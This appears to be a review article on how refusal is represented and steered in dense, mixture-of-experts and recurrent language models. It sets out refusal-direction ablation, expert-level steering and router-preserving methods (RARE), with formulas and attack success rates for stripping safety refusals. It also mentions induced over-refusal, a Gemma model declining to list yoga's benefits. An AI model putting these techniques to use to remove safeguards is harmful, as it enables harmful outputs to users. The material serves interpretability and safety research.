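# Refusal mechanisms in mixture-of-experts and non-transformer language models

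## How refusal is studied in dense transformers, and what other architectures change

Refusal is when a language model declines a request, usually because its developers trained it to treat such requests as harmful. Researchers study refusal by recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and altering them to see whether its behaviour changes. Most of this work concerns dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). The best-known result, from 2024, is that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether such a model refuses.

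Many newer models are built differently. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models send each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. State-space models and other recurrent models drop attention, the transformer's means of moving information between tokens, and carry context in a fixed-size memory. People who monitor or strengthen refusal with tools developed on dense models need to know whether the 2024 result holds in these models, as do people judging how easily a user could strip the refusals from an openly released model.

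### The residual stream and refusal training

A transformer keeps one vector per token, a list of some thousands of numbers, and every layer adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first gathers information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward network (an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result. For token $i$ at layer $l$:

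$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so information written early stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

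Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it, using example conversations and feedback on its answers, to follow harmless instructions and decline harmful ones. Researchers disagree about how much of refusal this later stage creates. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to compare the finished model's refusal direction with its nearest counterpart before fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.155. That is above chance, but it suggests that fine-tuning built most of the mechanism. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Connor Kissane and colleagues in which base models already refused fairly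 often before chat training, and refusal directions from the chat models transferred to them.

### The refusal direction

The 2024 result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, all of them dense. Each model processed 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions while the researchers recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

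$$\mu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t), \qquad \nu = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t), \qquad r = \mu - \nu$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as being short English instructions. It leaves all their average differences, which may include topic or wording as well as harm. The subtraction alone is therefore weak evidence that $r$ is a refusal direction, and the case for calling it one depends on what happens when someone changes it.

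To remove the direction, scale $r$ to length one, write the result as $\hat r$, and subtract from each activation the part that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

The product $\hat r^{\top} x$ is a single number, the extent to which $x$ points along $\hat r$. If $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (1, 0)$, that number is 3 and the edited activation is $(0, 4)$: the first component is gone and the second is untouched. Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and every token, so that no layer could restore the direction for the next. To induce refusal they did the reverse at one layer only:

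$$x' = x + r$$

Removing the direction tests whether refusal depends on it, and adding it tests whether it is enough to cause refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. After the direction was removed, they refused far fewer and began giving unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, but it consistently lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

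Arditi and colleagues presented their finding as an existence proof. They did not claim to have found the best direction or to know what it represents, and they said it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also warned that the finding might not hold in untested models.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is relevant to models without attention. Appending a certain string of nonsense to a harmful request made Qwen 1.8B comply. The researchers looked at the eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. With the string in place, those heads shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the string, and activation along the refusal direction fell to about its level on harmless prompts. The experiment covered only one model and one string, but it suggests that attention carries the evidence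 of harm forward to where the reply begins, which a model without attention would have to do some other way.

### Measuring compliance and reading activations

These experiments usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the tested model answered harmfully according to a judge, now normally another language model. Earlier work often searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted replies without them as successes. That method also counts gibberish as a success, and interventions on activations can produce gibberish. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a safety classifier as a second measure.

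Classifiers also overcount successful attacks. A judge that responds to subject or tone will mark an unsafe-sounding reply as a success even when it gives no real help. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, had two people check their automated judge. The checkers agreed with it 94.8% of the time, and its mistakes all overstated the attacks, which makes an attack look stronger than it is and a defence look weaker. The four judges that Bosco and Srinivasan compared agreed on only 72.8% of cases, so results also depend on the choice of judge.

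Differences in set-up can affect results more than anything else. For Llama-2 7B, Arditi and colleagues reported 22.6% success after removing the direction with the default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% without it. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the system prompt in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, but they got 0% and could not reproduce the 22.6%. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

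Linear probes provide a second kind of evidence, without intervening on the model. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to test what information they contain. It is usually scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless prompts 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A high AUROC can mislead if the harmful prompts merely use different words from the harmless ones, so careful studies match the two sets for wording and length.

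A signal that can be read from a model's activations also need not control its behavior. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When models were asked whether a harmless request could cause harm, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not. A probe could therefore detect harmful requests almost perfectly even when the model is about to comply.

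### One direction or several

Later work on dense models has complicated the single-direction account without overturning it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, adjusting a candidate until removing it suppressed refusal, adding it caused refusal, and removing it left answers to harmless prompts alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

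$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

of $N$ perpendicular basis directions, and every direction inside it should control refusal. Cones of up to five dimensions turned up in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though in the larger cones a growing share of sampled directions worked poorly.

Perpendicular directions can still interact, because removing one in an early layer may weaken another in a later one. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that leave each other's strength unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily raised attack success, and removing four or more worked better than removing the ordinary difference-of-means direction. This is fairly good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism, at least in that model.

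Piras and colleagues looked for multiple refusal directions that resemble one another. They divided the harmful prompts' activations into local clusters and subtracted the harmless average from each. In all eight models they tested, removing between two and seven of the resulting directions led to higher attack success than removing a single direction. The rate rose from 81.1% to 88.1% in Qwen 7B and from 15.1% to 88.1% in Llama-3 8B. Some of that difference may be due to how they chose the directions, since they used a search guided by attack success to select the combinations but no comparable search over candidates for the single direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports extracting such sets of directions in seconds in Qwen 2.5 and in the reasoning models of the Qwen 3 family.

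Refusal directions also vary with the reason for refusing. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including safety refusals, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Typical cosine similarities between them were 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the 11 had a similar effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. Many of the reported rates were at or near 100%, which would hide most differences, so the removal results are more informative. Removing a direction computed from a single category usually reversed less than a fifth of refusals across the full mix of harmful prompts, while removing one computed from all 11 categories reversed 69.5% to 87.1%, depending on the model. The prompts used to compute a direction can therefore determine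 whether a single direction appears to work, and a failed transfer to a new architecture might be due to the prompts.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions are needed to control refusal, counting only coherent replies as successes. One direction was enough for safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and adding more helped little. The researchers also told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Five directions could not reliably undo that kind of refusal. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies started to become incoherent.

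These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Wang and colleagues counted any coherent reply that did not refuse as a success, while Piras and colleagues required an answer that a judge considered harmful, with each model's default system prompt in place. One well-chosen direction is often enough to shift safety refusals in a dense model, but other directions can also do so, and in some models much of the refusal remains. Likewise, finding one direction that works in an MoE or recurrent model would not show that refusal has only one source there.

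### What a mixture-of-experts layer changes

An MoE model is still a transformer. Its attention works as before, but many parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, take the place of the single one in a layer. A small network called the router scores the experts for each token and selects the top $k$. In the notation of *RouterInterp* (2026), a study of how routers specialise, the router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix $W_r$ to get scores $h(x) = W_r x$, turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the outputs of the selected set $\mathcal{T}$:

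$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j(x)}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Take one token, four experts and $k = 2$. If the scores are 1, −1, 2 and 0, the weights come to about 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. The router selects experts 3 and 1, experts 2 and 4 do no work, and the layer's output is

$$y = 0.64\,E_3(x) + 0.24\,E_1(x)$$

Some models rescale the surviving weights to sum to one, as described in *Unifying Mixture of Experts and Multi-Head Latent Attention for Efficient Language Models* (2025). Here they would become 0.73 and 0.27.

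Suppose that only expert 3's output has a component along the refusal direction, of size 5. The layer then adds about 3.2 along that direction. If a change of wording lowers expert 3's score from 2 to −0.5, the router picks experts 1 and 4, and the layer adds nothing along that direction. This happens without any changes to the weights or direct edits to the residual stream. A dense layer has no routing to change, since its one feed-forward network processes every token.

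Many designs soften the all-or-nothing choice with shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) combined them with a finer division of the routed experts. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations; splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the shared experts are there to hold knowledge common to many contexts, so that the routed ones need not duplicate it. With $K_s$ shared experts out of $M$, and $u$ for the token's vector after attention, the layer computes

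$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(u) + \sum_{i=K_s+1}^{M} g_i(u)\,E_i(u)$$

where $g_i$ is zero for every routed expert outside the top $k$. If a shared expert contributes to refusal, a change in routing cannot switch that contribution off, though it can still alter the vector the expert receives in later layers.

Major developers use these designs. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active for each token, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026). V4 also modifies the residual connections, so the simple sums given earlier don't describe it exactly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models in Reblitz-Richardson's comparison, is a much smaller MoE model with open weights.

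### What a recurrent state changes

Attention gives each token access to the vectors of all earlier tokens, so the stored context grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size. At each token, it decays part of the old state, adds information from the new token, and computes its output from the result. Any information the model retains about an instruction given 1,000 tokens ago must therefore have survived 1,000 updates. State-space models work this way. The best-known family is Mamba, whose "selective scan" lets the input control how much each token changes the state. RWKV also works this way, but with a different update rule. Hybrid models, such as Zamba2-7B, mix attention layers with recurrent or state-space layers. Bosco and Srinivasan tested Zamba2-7B alongside Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6. Text-diffusion models refine many tokens at once and do not write strictly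 from left to right, but they usually contain a transformer and so fall outside this comparison.

Recurrent layers in these models still add their outputs to a residual stream, so researchers can compute a difference of means in Mamba and apply the same two formulas. However, it is no longer certain where to take the measurement. Two options are the accumulated stream and the write site, where a layer's new output can be read before it joins the stream.

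### What "carrying over" would mean

Whether the dense-model result carries over involves three questions, and the answers can differ within one model. The first is whether a refusal direction exists, meaning that harmful and harmless prompts differ consistently along it. The second is where it can be read, whether in the residual stream, at a write site, or inside particular experts. The third is whether it controls behaviour, so that removing it makes the model comply and adding it makes the model refuse, while a random direction of the same size does neither. A probe with perfect AUROC does not show that the direction controls behaviour.

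A new architecture could also make refusal more fragile even if the refusal direction works just as it does in a dense model. An MoE model might depend on a few experts to write that direction, and a test confined to the residual stream would miss this weakness. In a recurrent model, evidence of harm might fade from the state before the reply begins.

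## The refusal direction in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have a refusal direction, and steering with it suppresses refusal about as strongly as it does in dense models. The best evidence is in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026). It is less clear which parts of an MoE layer produce the direction. Researchers also disagree about whether the router needs protection during steering, since the steering vector can change which experts the router selects as well as the input those experts receive.

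### Steering a whole layer

Marbut and colleagues worked with GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. These models have 32, 8 and 64 experts per layer, of which the router selects 4, 2 and 8. The researchers computed the refusal direction $r$ as in the dense-model work, then subtracted the whole vector at one layer, for every token:

$$x' = x - r$$

This shifts every token by the same amount, unlike the projection described earlier. A search over layers and token positions selected the vector that most reduced the probability of typical refusal words while leaving the model's other predictions mostly intact.

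Each model answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench under three conditions: no system prompt, a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and a longer prompt with general safety guidelines. GPT-4o judged the replies. Steering brought the attack success rate to between 66% and 94% in all nine combinations of model and condition. With no system prompt, the rate on GPT-OSS rose from 10% to 94%.

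Marbut and colleagues did not test whether adding the direction makes these models refuse harmless requests, and they did not compare it with a random vector. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) includes a random comparison for GLM-5.3-Flash, a much larger MoE model with 320 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction lowered the model's refusal rate on one benchmark from 99% to 32%, while removing a random direction left it at 99%. The paper tested only one random direction, but the difference is very large.

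### Steering with the output of individual experts

The full-layer vector mixes together the layer's attention output, the outputs of the selected experts and everything that earlier layers wrote. To isolate one expert, Marbut and colleagues added a large number to its router score, which pushed its weight close to 1 and the other weights close to 0. The feed-forward output of the layer was then approximately $E_e(x)$, the output of expert $e$ alone. They repeated this for every expert and computed a separate difference of means for each:

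$$v_e = \mathrm{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,E_e(x) - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,E_e(x)$$

Without the forcing, rarely selected experts would have had too few outputs to average. The drawback is that many of these averages include outputs for tokens that the expert would never normally process.

The researchers used these directions in two ways. In the one-expert version, they subtracted a single expert's direction from the layer's feed-forward output $y$, in proportion to the router's ordinary weight for that expert:

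$$y' = y - c\,g_e(x)\,v_e$$

Here $c$ is a strength that they chose by search. The subtraction applied even to tokens for which the router had not selected the expert. In the all-experts version, each selected expert lost its own direction:

$$y' = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\,\big(E_i(x) - c\,v_i\big)$$

They ran each version with a free search and a fixed search. The free search could vary the layer and token position, but in the one-expert version it covered only experts that the router selected at noticeably different rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The fixed search used the layer and position that had worked best for full-layer steering.

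With a free location, both versions reached 78% of the full-layer attack success rate on average. With the fixed location, one expert reached 54% and all experts 61%. In the table, the "unsteered" and "full layer" columns are attack success rates in percent, and the last four columns are percentages of the full-layer rate.

| Model | System prompt | Unsteered | Full layer | One expert, free | All experts, free | One expert, fixed | All experts, fixed |
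|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | none | 10 | 94 | 78 | 63 | 69 | 87 |
| GPT-OSS | short | 0 | 66 | 112 | 77 | 53 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS | long | 0 | 83 | 34 | 66 | 16 | 52 |
| Mixtral | none | 46 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 49 | 68 |
| Mixtral | short | 8 | 77 | 27 | 77 | 9 | 31 |
| Mixtral | long | 6 | 77 | 94 | 73 | 1 | 10 |
| OLMoE | none | 64 | 90 | 101 | 92 | 97 | 88 |
| OLMoE | short | 35 | 94 | 84 | 67 | 100 | 62 |
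| OLMoE | long | 52 | 93 | 81 | 94 | 95 | 83 |

The averages are somewhat misleading because the percentages aren't adjusted for what each model does without steering. With no system prompt, unsteered OLMoE already answered 64% of the harmful requests, which is 71% of its full-layer rate, so its high scores are weak evidence about its experts. Similarly, Mixtral's 49% for one expert at the fixed location corresponds to an attack success rate of about 45%, while the unsteered model scored 46%. Subtracting the unsteered rate before dividing lowers the free-location averages to about 73% for one expert and 72% for all, and the fixed-location averages to about 45% and 48%. The gap between free and fixed locations remains, but the advantage of using all the experts mostly disappears.

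Marbut and colleagues interpret the gap as refusal signal that bypasses the experts. That fits Mixtral, which still refused 48% of requests, averaged over the three system prompts, when they steered one expert at the fixed location. It fits GPT-OSS less well, because the same intervention left only 3% of replies as refusals, fewer than the 9% under full-layer steering. Another 59% of replies neither refused nor answered, and many of these were incoherent or contained stray reasoning about how to respond. Much of the gap in GPT-OSS therefore seems to come from the model failing to produce a usable answer once it no longer refuses.

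The fixed-location search also missed some good candidates. Steering with the expert whose direction most resembled the full-layer vector recovered 60% of the full-layer rate on average, compared with 54% for the expert the search picked. The 54% is therefore better read as a lower bound on what one expert at that location can do.

A successful one-expert result shows that the expert's output differs between harmful and harmless prompts in a way that can influence refusal. It does not show that refusal normally depends on that expert. The selected strengths were usually well above 1, so the intervention could subtract far more than the expert would have written. Another vector pointing partly along the refusal direction might have worked equally well.

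### Learned refusal and prompt-driven refusal

System prompts weakened expert-level steering much more at the fixed location than at free ones. Across both fixed-location versions, recovery averaged 76% with no system prompt, 54% with the short one and 43% with the long one. OLMoE, which refuses weakly to begin with, changed little. Excluding OLMoE, the averages were 68%, 41% and 20%.

To explain this, Marbut and colleagues propose that refusal has two pathways, with the experts holding refusal learned in training and attention carrying refusal due to instructions in a system prompt. They draw on research by Mor Geva and colleagues, in which attention retrieves information from the context and feed-forward layers store information from training. If this proposal is right, a safety prompt adds a signal that does not pass through the experts, so steering with the experts' outputs misses it.

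Their experiments don't establish this. The residual stream entering a layer contains the outputs of all earlier experts and attention, so the part of the signal that bypasses one layer's experts may still have come from experts in earlier layers. A simpler possible explanation is that safety prompts just make refusal stronger, so that a partial intervention fails while a fuller one still succeeds. Full-layer steering also weakened, from 92% to 77% in Mixtral and from 94% to 66% in GPT-OSS with the short prompt.

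Marbut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate attention in the same way. That test would involve computing a direction from attention outputs alone, steering with it, and checking whether it recovers a larger share of the full effect when a system prompt is present, as the hypothesis predicts.

Experiments on dense models offer partial evidence. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from individual attention and feed-forward outputs in four models. Attention provided most of the signal separating harmful from harmless content, while the feed-forward contributions were more spread out and some worked against the refusal direction. Still, the sets of components that reproduced most of the steering effect always included both types, with two to five attention components and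 seven to nine feed-forward ones. Attention therefore seems to help detect harmful requests as well as read system prompts, which makes a clean division between the two pathways less likely.

Wang and colleagues' results on two dense models give another reason for doubt. Removing one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests whether or not an added instruction told the model to refuse them. That instruction resembles the short system prompt in the MoE experiments. If attention and feed-forward layers are separate sources of refusal in the dense models, they probably write to much the same direction. Refusal was much harder to suppress when the instruction was to refuse everything, so some refusal caused by prompts may still work differently.

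*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* comes closest to running the missing test in an MoE model. Removing the direction from GLM-5.3-Flash's attention outputs alone lowered its refusal rate by about 4 percentage points, and removing it from the routed experts alone lowered it by 15. Removing it from every component that writes to the residual stream lowered it by 78. One plausible reason is that either source can write enough of the direction to trigger refusal when the direction is removed from the other. If so, testing attention alone could greatly understate its contribution. The experiment covers a single model and does not compare system prompts, and the researchers caution that it does not show where refusal is represented.

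### Whether routing statistics predict steering directions

Several groups have looked for "safety experts", which the router selects more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Marbut and colleagues tested whether these experts also supply good steering directions.

They ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through each model and looked at the last five tokens of each prompt. For every expert, they counted how often it had the highest router score in its layer, then subtracted its rate on harmless prompts from its rate on harmful ones. Most experts showed little difference. A few stood out clearly in GPT-OSS and OLMoE, while the differences in Mixtral were more diffuse.

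These differences predicted steering effects poorly. Their rank correlation with an early measure of steering effect ranged from −0.35 to 0.32 across the nine combinations of model and system prompt. A more direct test compared experts with large routing differences, in either direction, with randomly chosen experts with small ones. The first group did significantly better only in GPT-OSS, under all three system prompts. With no system prompt, attack success there averaged 32% for the first group and 12% for the random experts. OLMoE showed no reliable difference, and in Mixtral the random experts did better under both safety prompts.

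Part of the problem may be that the method counts only how often each expert ranks first. In GPT-OSS, the four selected experts together receive only about 15% of the router's total weight before any rescaling, compared with the 12.5% they would receive if all 32 experts were weighted equally. The top expert has 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. Counting only first places therefore makes very small differences in score look like specialisation.

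Marbut and colleagues also suggest that their statistic picks out experts that detect harm, whereas steering needs experts that help produce the refusal. They did not test this explanation, but it would fit the separate harmfulness and refusal signals found in dense models. SAFEx, a method for finding safety-critical experts, makes a similar distinction.

### How steering can disturb the router

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RARE* that steering methods designed for dense models often fail in MoE models because they change the routing. Their method, router-agnostic representation engineering (RARE), steers a model while keeping its router scores almost constant. They were motivated by comparisons in which routing depended more on a request's subject than on whether the model refused it.

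Let $R$ be the router's matrix at one layer, with one row for each expert, and let $h$ be the vector that the router receives. Adding a steering vector $u$ changes the scores from $Rh$ to

$$R(h + u) = Rh + Ru$$

Adding a steering vector $u$ to a token's hidden state changes the router's scores by $Ru$, where $R$ is the router's weight matrix. If this changes which experts rank highest, the token goes to different experts, which may respond to the vector differently from those active when researchers computed it. The scores stay the same if $u$ is in the router's null space, meaning $Ru = 0$.

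The entries of $Ru$ are the dot products of $u$ with the rows of $R$, so a vector in the null space is perpendicular to every row. To find the part of $u$ with this property, choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows and make them the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $QQ^{\top}u$ is the part of $u$ that can affect the scores, and subtracting it leaves the projection onto the null space:

$$u_{\perp} = (I - QQ^{\top})\,u$$

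Every row of $R$ is a combination of the columns of $Q$, which means that $RQQ^{\top} = R$. Therefore

$$Ru_{\perp} = Ru - RQQ^{\top}u = Ru - Ru = 0$$

Suppose a router selects one of two experts, with rows $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The hidden state $h = (2,1,0)$ gets scores of 2 and 1, so the router selects expert 1. Adding the steering vector $u = (-2,1,3)$ gives $(0,2,3)$, which changes the scores to 0 and 2 and switches the token to expert 2.

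Both rows lie in the first two coordinates, so the projection keeps only the third, giving $u_{\perp} = (0,0,3)$. Adding this produces $(2,1,3)$. The scores are still 2 and 1, so expert 1 processes the token, but the last coordinate of its input is now 3 instead of 0.

In a real model, the projection usually removes a much smaller fraction of the dimensions. Mixtral's router has 8 rows in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the projection removes at most 8 dimensions. A random vector would lose about 0.2% of its squared length on average. A steering vector could lose more, because harmful and harmless prompts may differ along directions that the router uses.

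The projection protects only the router at the edited layer. In the example, if the next layer's router had an expert with row $(0,0,1)$ and the 3 reached it unchanged, that expert's score would rise by 3. In practice, the selected experts and later attention transform the edit nonlinearly, and the result generally has some component that changes a later router's scores.

To limit this drift, Zhang and colleagues first run the model without steering and store the router's input $h^0$ at selected layers. During the steered run, if the router's input at one of those layers is $h'$, they replace it with

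$$\tilde h = h^0 + (I - QQ^{\top})(h' - h^0)$$

using that layer's own $Q$. This keeps the part of the change that its router cannot register and discards the rest, so that $R\tilde h = Rh^0$.

They checked this on Mixtral by measuring the cosine distance between the steered and unsteered router scores, where 0 means the two point the same way. In the last 16 layers, ordinary steering produced distances of 0.038 to 0.119. With the projection and correction, most distances were below 0.00001 and the largest was 0.004.

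### RARE's results

Zhang and colleagues first applied four existing steering methods, which the paper does not name, to Mixtral. The methods averaged 9.5% attack success when routing could change and 51.8% when the researchers preserved the original routing decisions. Unsteered Mixtral scored 12.0% elsewhere in the paper, so when routing could change, the methods did no better than no steering.

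Attention in dense transformers is loosely comparable to expert routing, since attention scores also depend on the input and determine which earlier tokens supply information. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal in three dense models while holding every attention score at its unsteered value. Steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so it seems to work mainly by changing the information that attention carries, with little need to change which tokens that information comes from. Holding Mixtral's routing fixed changed the effect of steering much more, and made it stronger.

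Zhang and colleagues then tested RARE on six models, using harmful requests from JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The last two columns show results for the same steering vectors, layers and strengths, with and without routing preservation.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered, routing free to change | Steered, routing preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 8.5 | 13.5 | 77.5 |
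| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.0 | 19.5 | 59.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 6.5 | 9.5 | 35.0 |
| Phi-mini-MoE | 9.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.0 | 15.5 | 73.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.5 | 9.5 | 35.5 |
| Average | 8.9 | 14.6 | 53.3 |

All six models improved, by between 20.0 and 64.0 percentage points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the only one with shared experts, improved the most. Shared experts process the steered vector whichever other experts the router selects, but one model is not enough to tell whether they explain the larger gain.

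The comparison probably overstates RARE's advantage somewhat. The researchers chose each steering strength by its validation results, apparently with routing preservation in place, and then used the same strength without it. Ordinary steering might have performed better with a separately chosen strength.

The choice of vector also had a large effect. The method that averaged 53.3% uses both the mean activations of the harmful and harmless sets and the variation within each set. A plain difference of means with the same routing protection averaged only 21.5%, although it reached 40.5% on Mixtral. Preserving the routing was therefore not enough to make the simplest kind of refusal direction work well in this set-up.

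RARE keeps the router scores constant, but it still had substantial side effects. Average accuracy on a small sample of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.8% to 67.8%. In a separate experiment on changing facts, RARE made the model prefer the new fact in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but the share of neighbouring facts that the model got right dropped from 85.0% to 22.9%.

### Why the two sets of Mixtral results differ

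Marbut and colleagues steered Mixtral without protecting the router and reached attack success rates of 77% to 92%. Those rates are hard to reconcile with 9.5%, or even with the 59.0% that RARE achieved. The gap is similar for GPT-OSS, where Marbut and colleagues reached 66% to 94% and RARE reached 35.5%.

The steering methods are probably the main reason. Zhang and colleagues added vectors at well over half of each model's layers, so routing changes could build up from layer to layer. They chose the layers where average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differed most, without first testing how steering there affected behaviour. Marbut and colleagues intervened at one layer, after a search that tested candidates and penalised those that disturbed the model's other predictions. That search would tend to reject a vector that sent tokens to unsuitable experts. Neither group tested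 this explanation, which would require recording Mixtral's router scores while applying the single-layer vector.

Differences in baseline explain less of the gap between the studies. Unsteered Mixtral answered 46% of harmful requests in the first study and 12.0% in the second, so the set-up or scoring clearly differed. However, with system prompts, the unsteered rate in the first study dropped to 8% and 6%, and steering still raised the rate to 77% both times. For GPT-OSS, the baselines were close, at 10% without a system prompt in the first study and 6.5% in the second. One difference is that Marbut and colleagues made GPT-OSS answer without its usual written reasoning, which may have made it easier to steer.

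The studies also used different judges. Marbut and colleagues counted any substantive answer on the topic as a success, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, which requires a clear instance of the harmful behaviour requested. Human raters using Marbut and colleagues' definition agreed with the GPT-4o judge on 84.5% of replies. They marked 383 of about 750 replies as full answers and the judge marked 408, so the judge overcounted only slightly under that definition.

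The HarmBench classifier may instead undercount successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared eight automated judges on identical replies from two dense Llama models. For replies to an attack that adds nonsense text to the prompt, the classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes a human annotator had marked and counted 6 that the annotator had not. Only one person labelled these replies, and many of the misses involved misinformation, so the error rate may differ for other requests.

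Wan and colleagues also judged replies after removing the refusal direction, though without human labels. With each of the eight judges, the success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than under the nonsense-text attack. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured success rate by tens of points, but it is unlikely to turn a rate above 77% into one below 10%.

The two studies suggest that routing changes can ruin some kinds of steering in MoE models, particularly steering that edits many layers at once. They do not show that steering an MoE model requires protecting the routing, since a well-chosen vector at one layer worked without this protection.

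### How widely refusal is spread across layers

Subtracting the refusal direction at a single layer can work even if many layers produce refusal, because one subtraction can cancel what many earlier layers contributed. Later layers can then add the direction back, and single-layer steering should become less reliable as more layers do this.

In July 2026, researchers who had tried to remove refusal from 24 open models reported that it was spread widely across layers, especially in trillion-parameter MoE models such as Kimi K2. They found that a model's type of safety training and its architecture were the most reliable predictors of how it responded to these attempts. Marbut and colleagues expect their own results to hold in full-size MoE models, but the largest model they tested had 47 billion parameters.

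*Refusal Steering* (2025) reports how closely activations along a steering vector tracked the tendency to refuse at each layer of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an MoE model with 80 billion parameters. The correlation peaked at 0.835 in the deeper layers. A late peak would be expected if many layers contribute to refusal, because the residual stream carries their combined output. The peak therefore does not show that the deeper layers create refusal.

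The same vector was spread over many coordinates, and the ten largest accounted for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. A single direction can have thousands of non-zero coordinates, so this spread does not justify the inference in *Refusal Steering* that refusal is not concentrated in a single direction.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* provides better evidence that one direction is not enough. After researchers removed the direction from GLM-5.3-Flash, the model still refused 62% of requests involving violence and 50% of those involving sexual content, but only 15% of those about illegal goods. The prompts used to compute the direction were mostly about illegal procedures, which might explain the pattern. But some refusals remained even when the researchers removed up to 12 directions computed from the resistant categories themselves.

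## Finding the experts that refusal depends on

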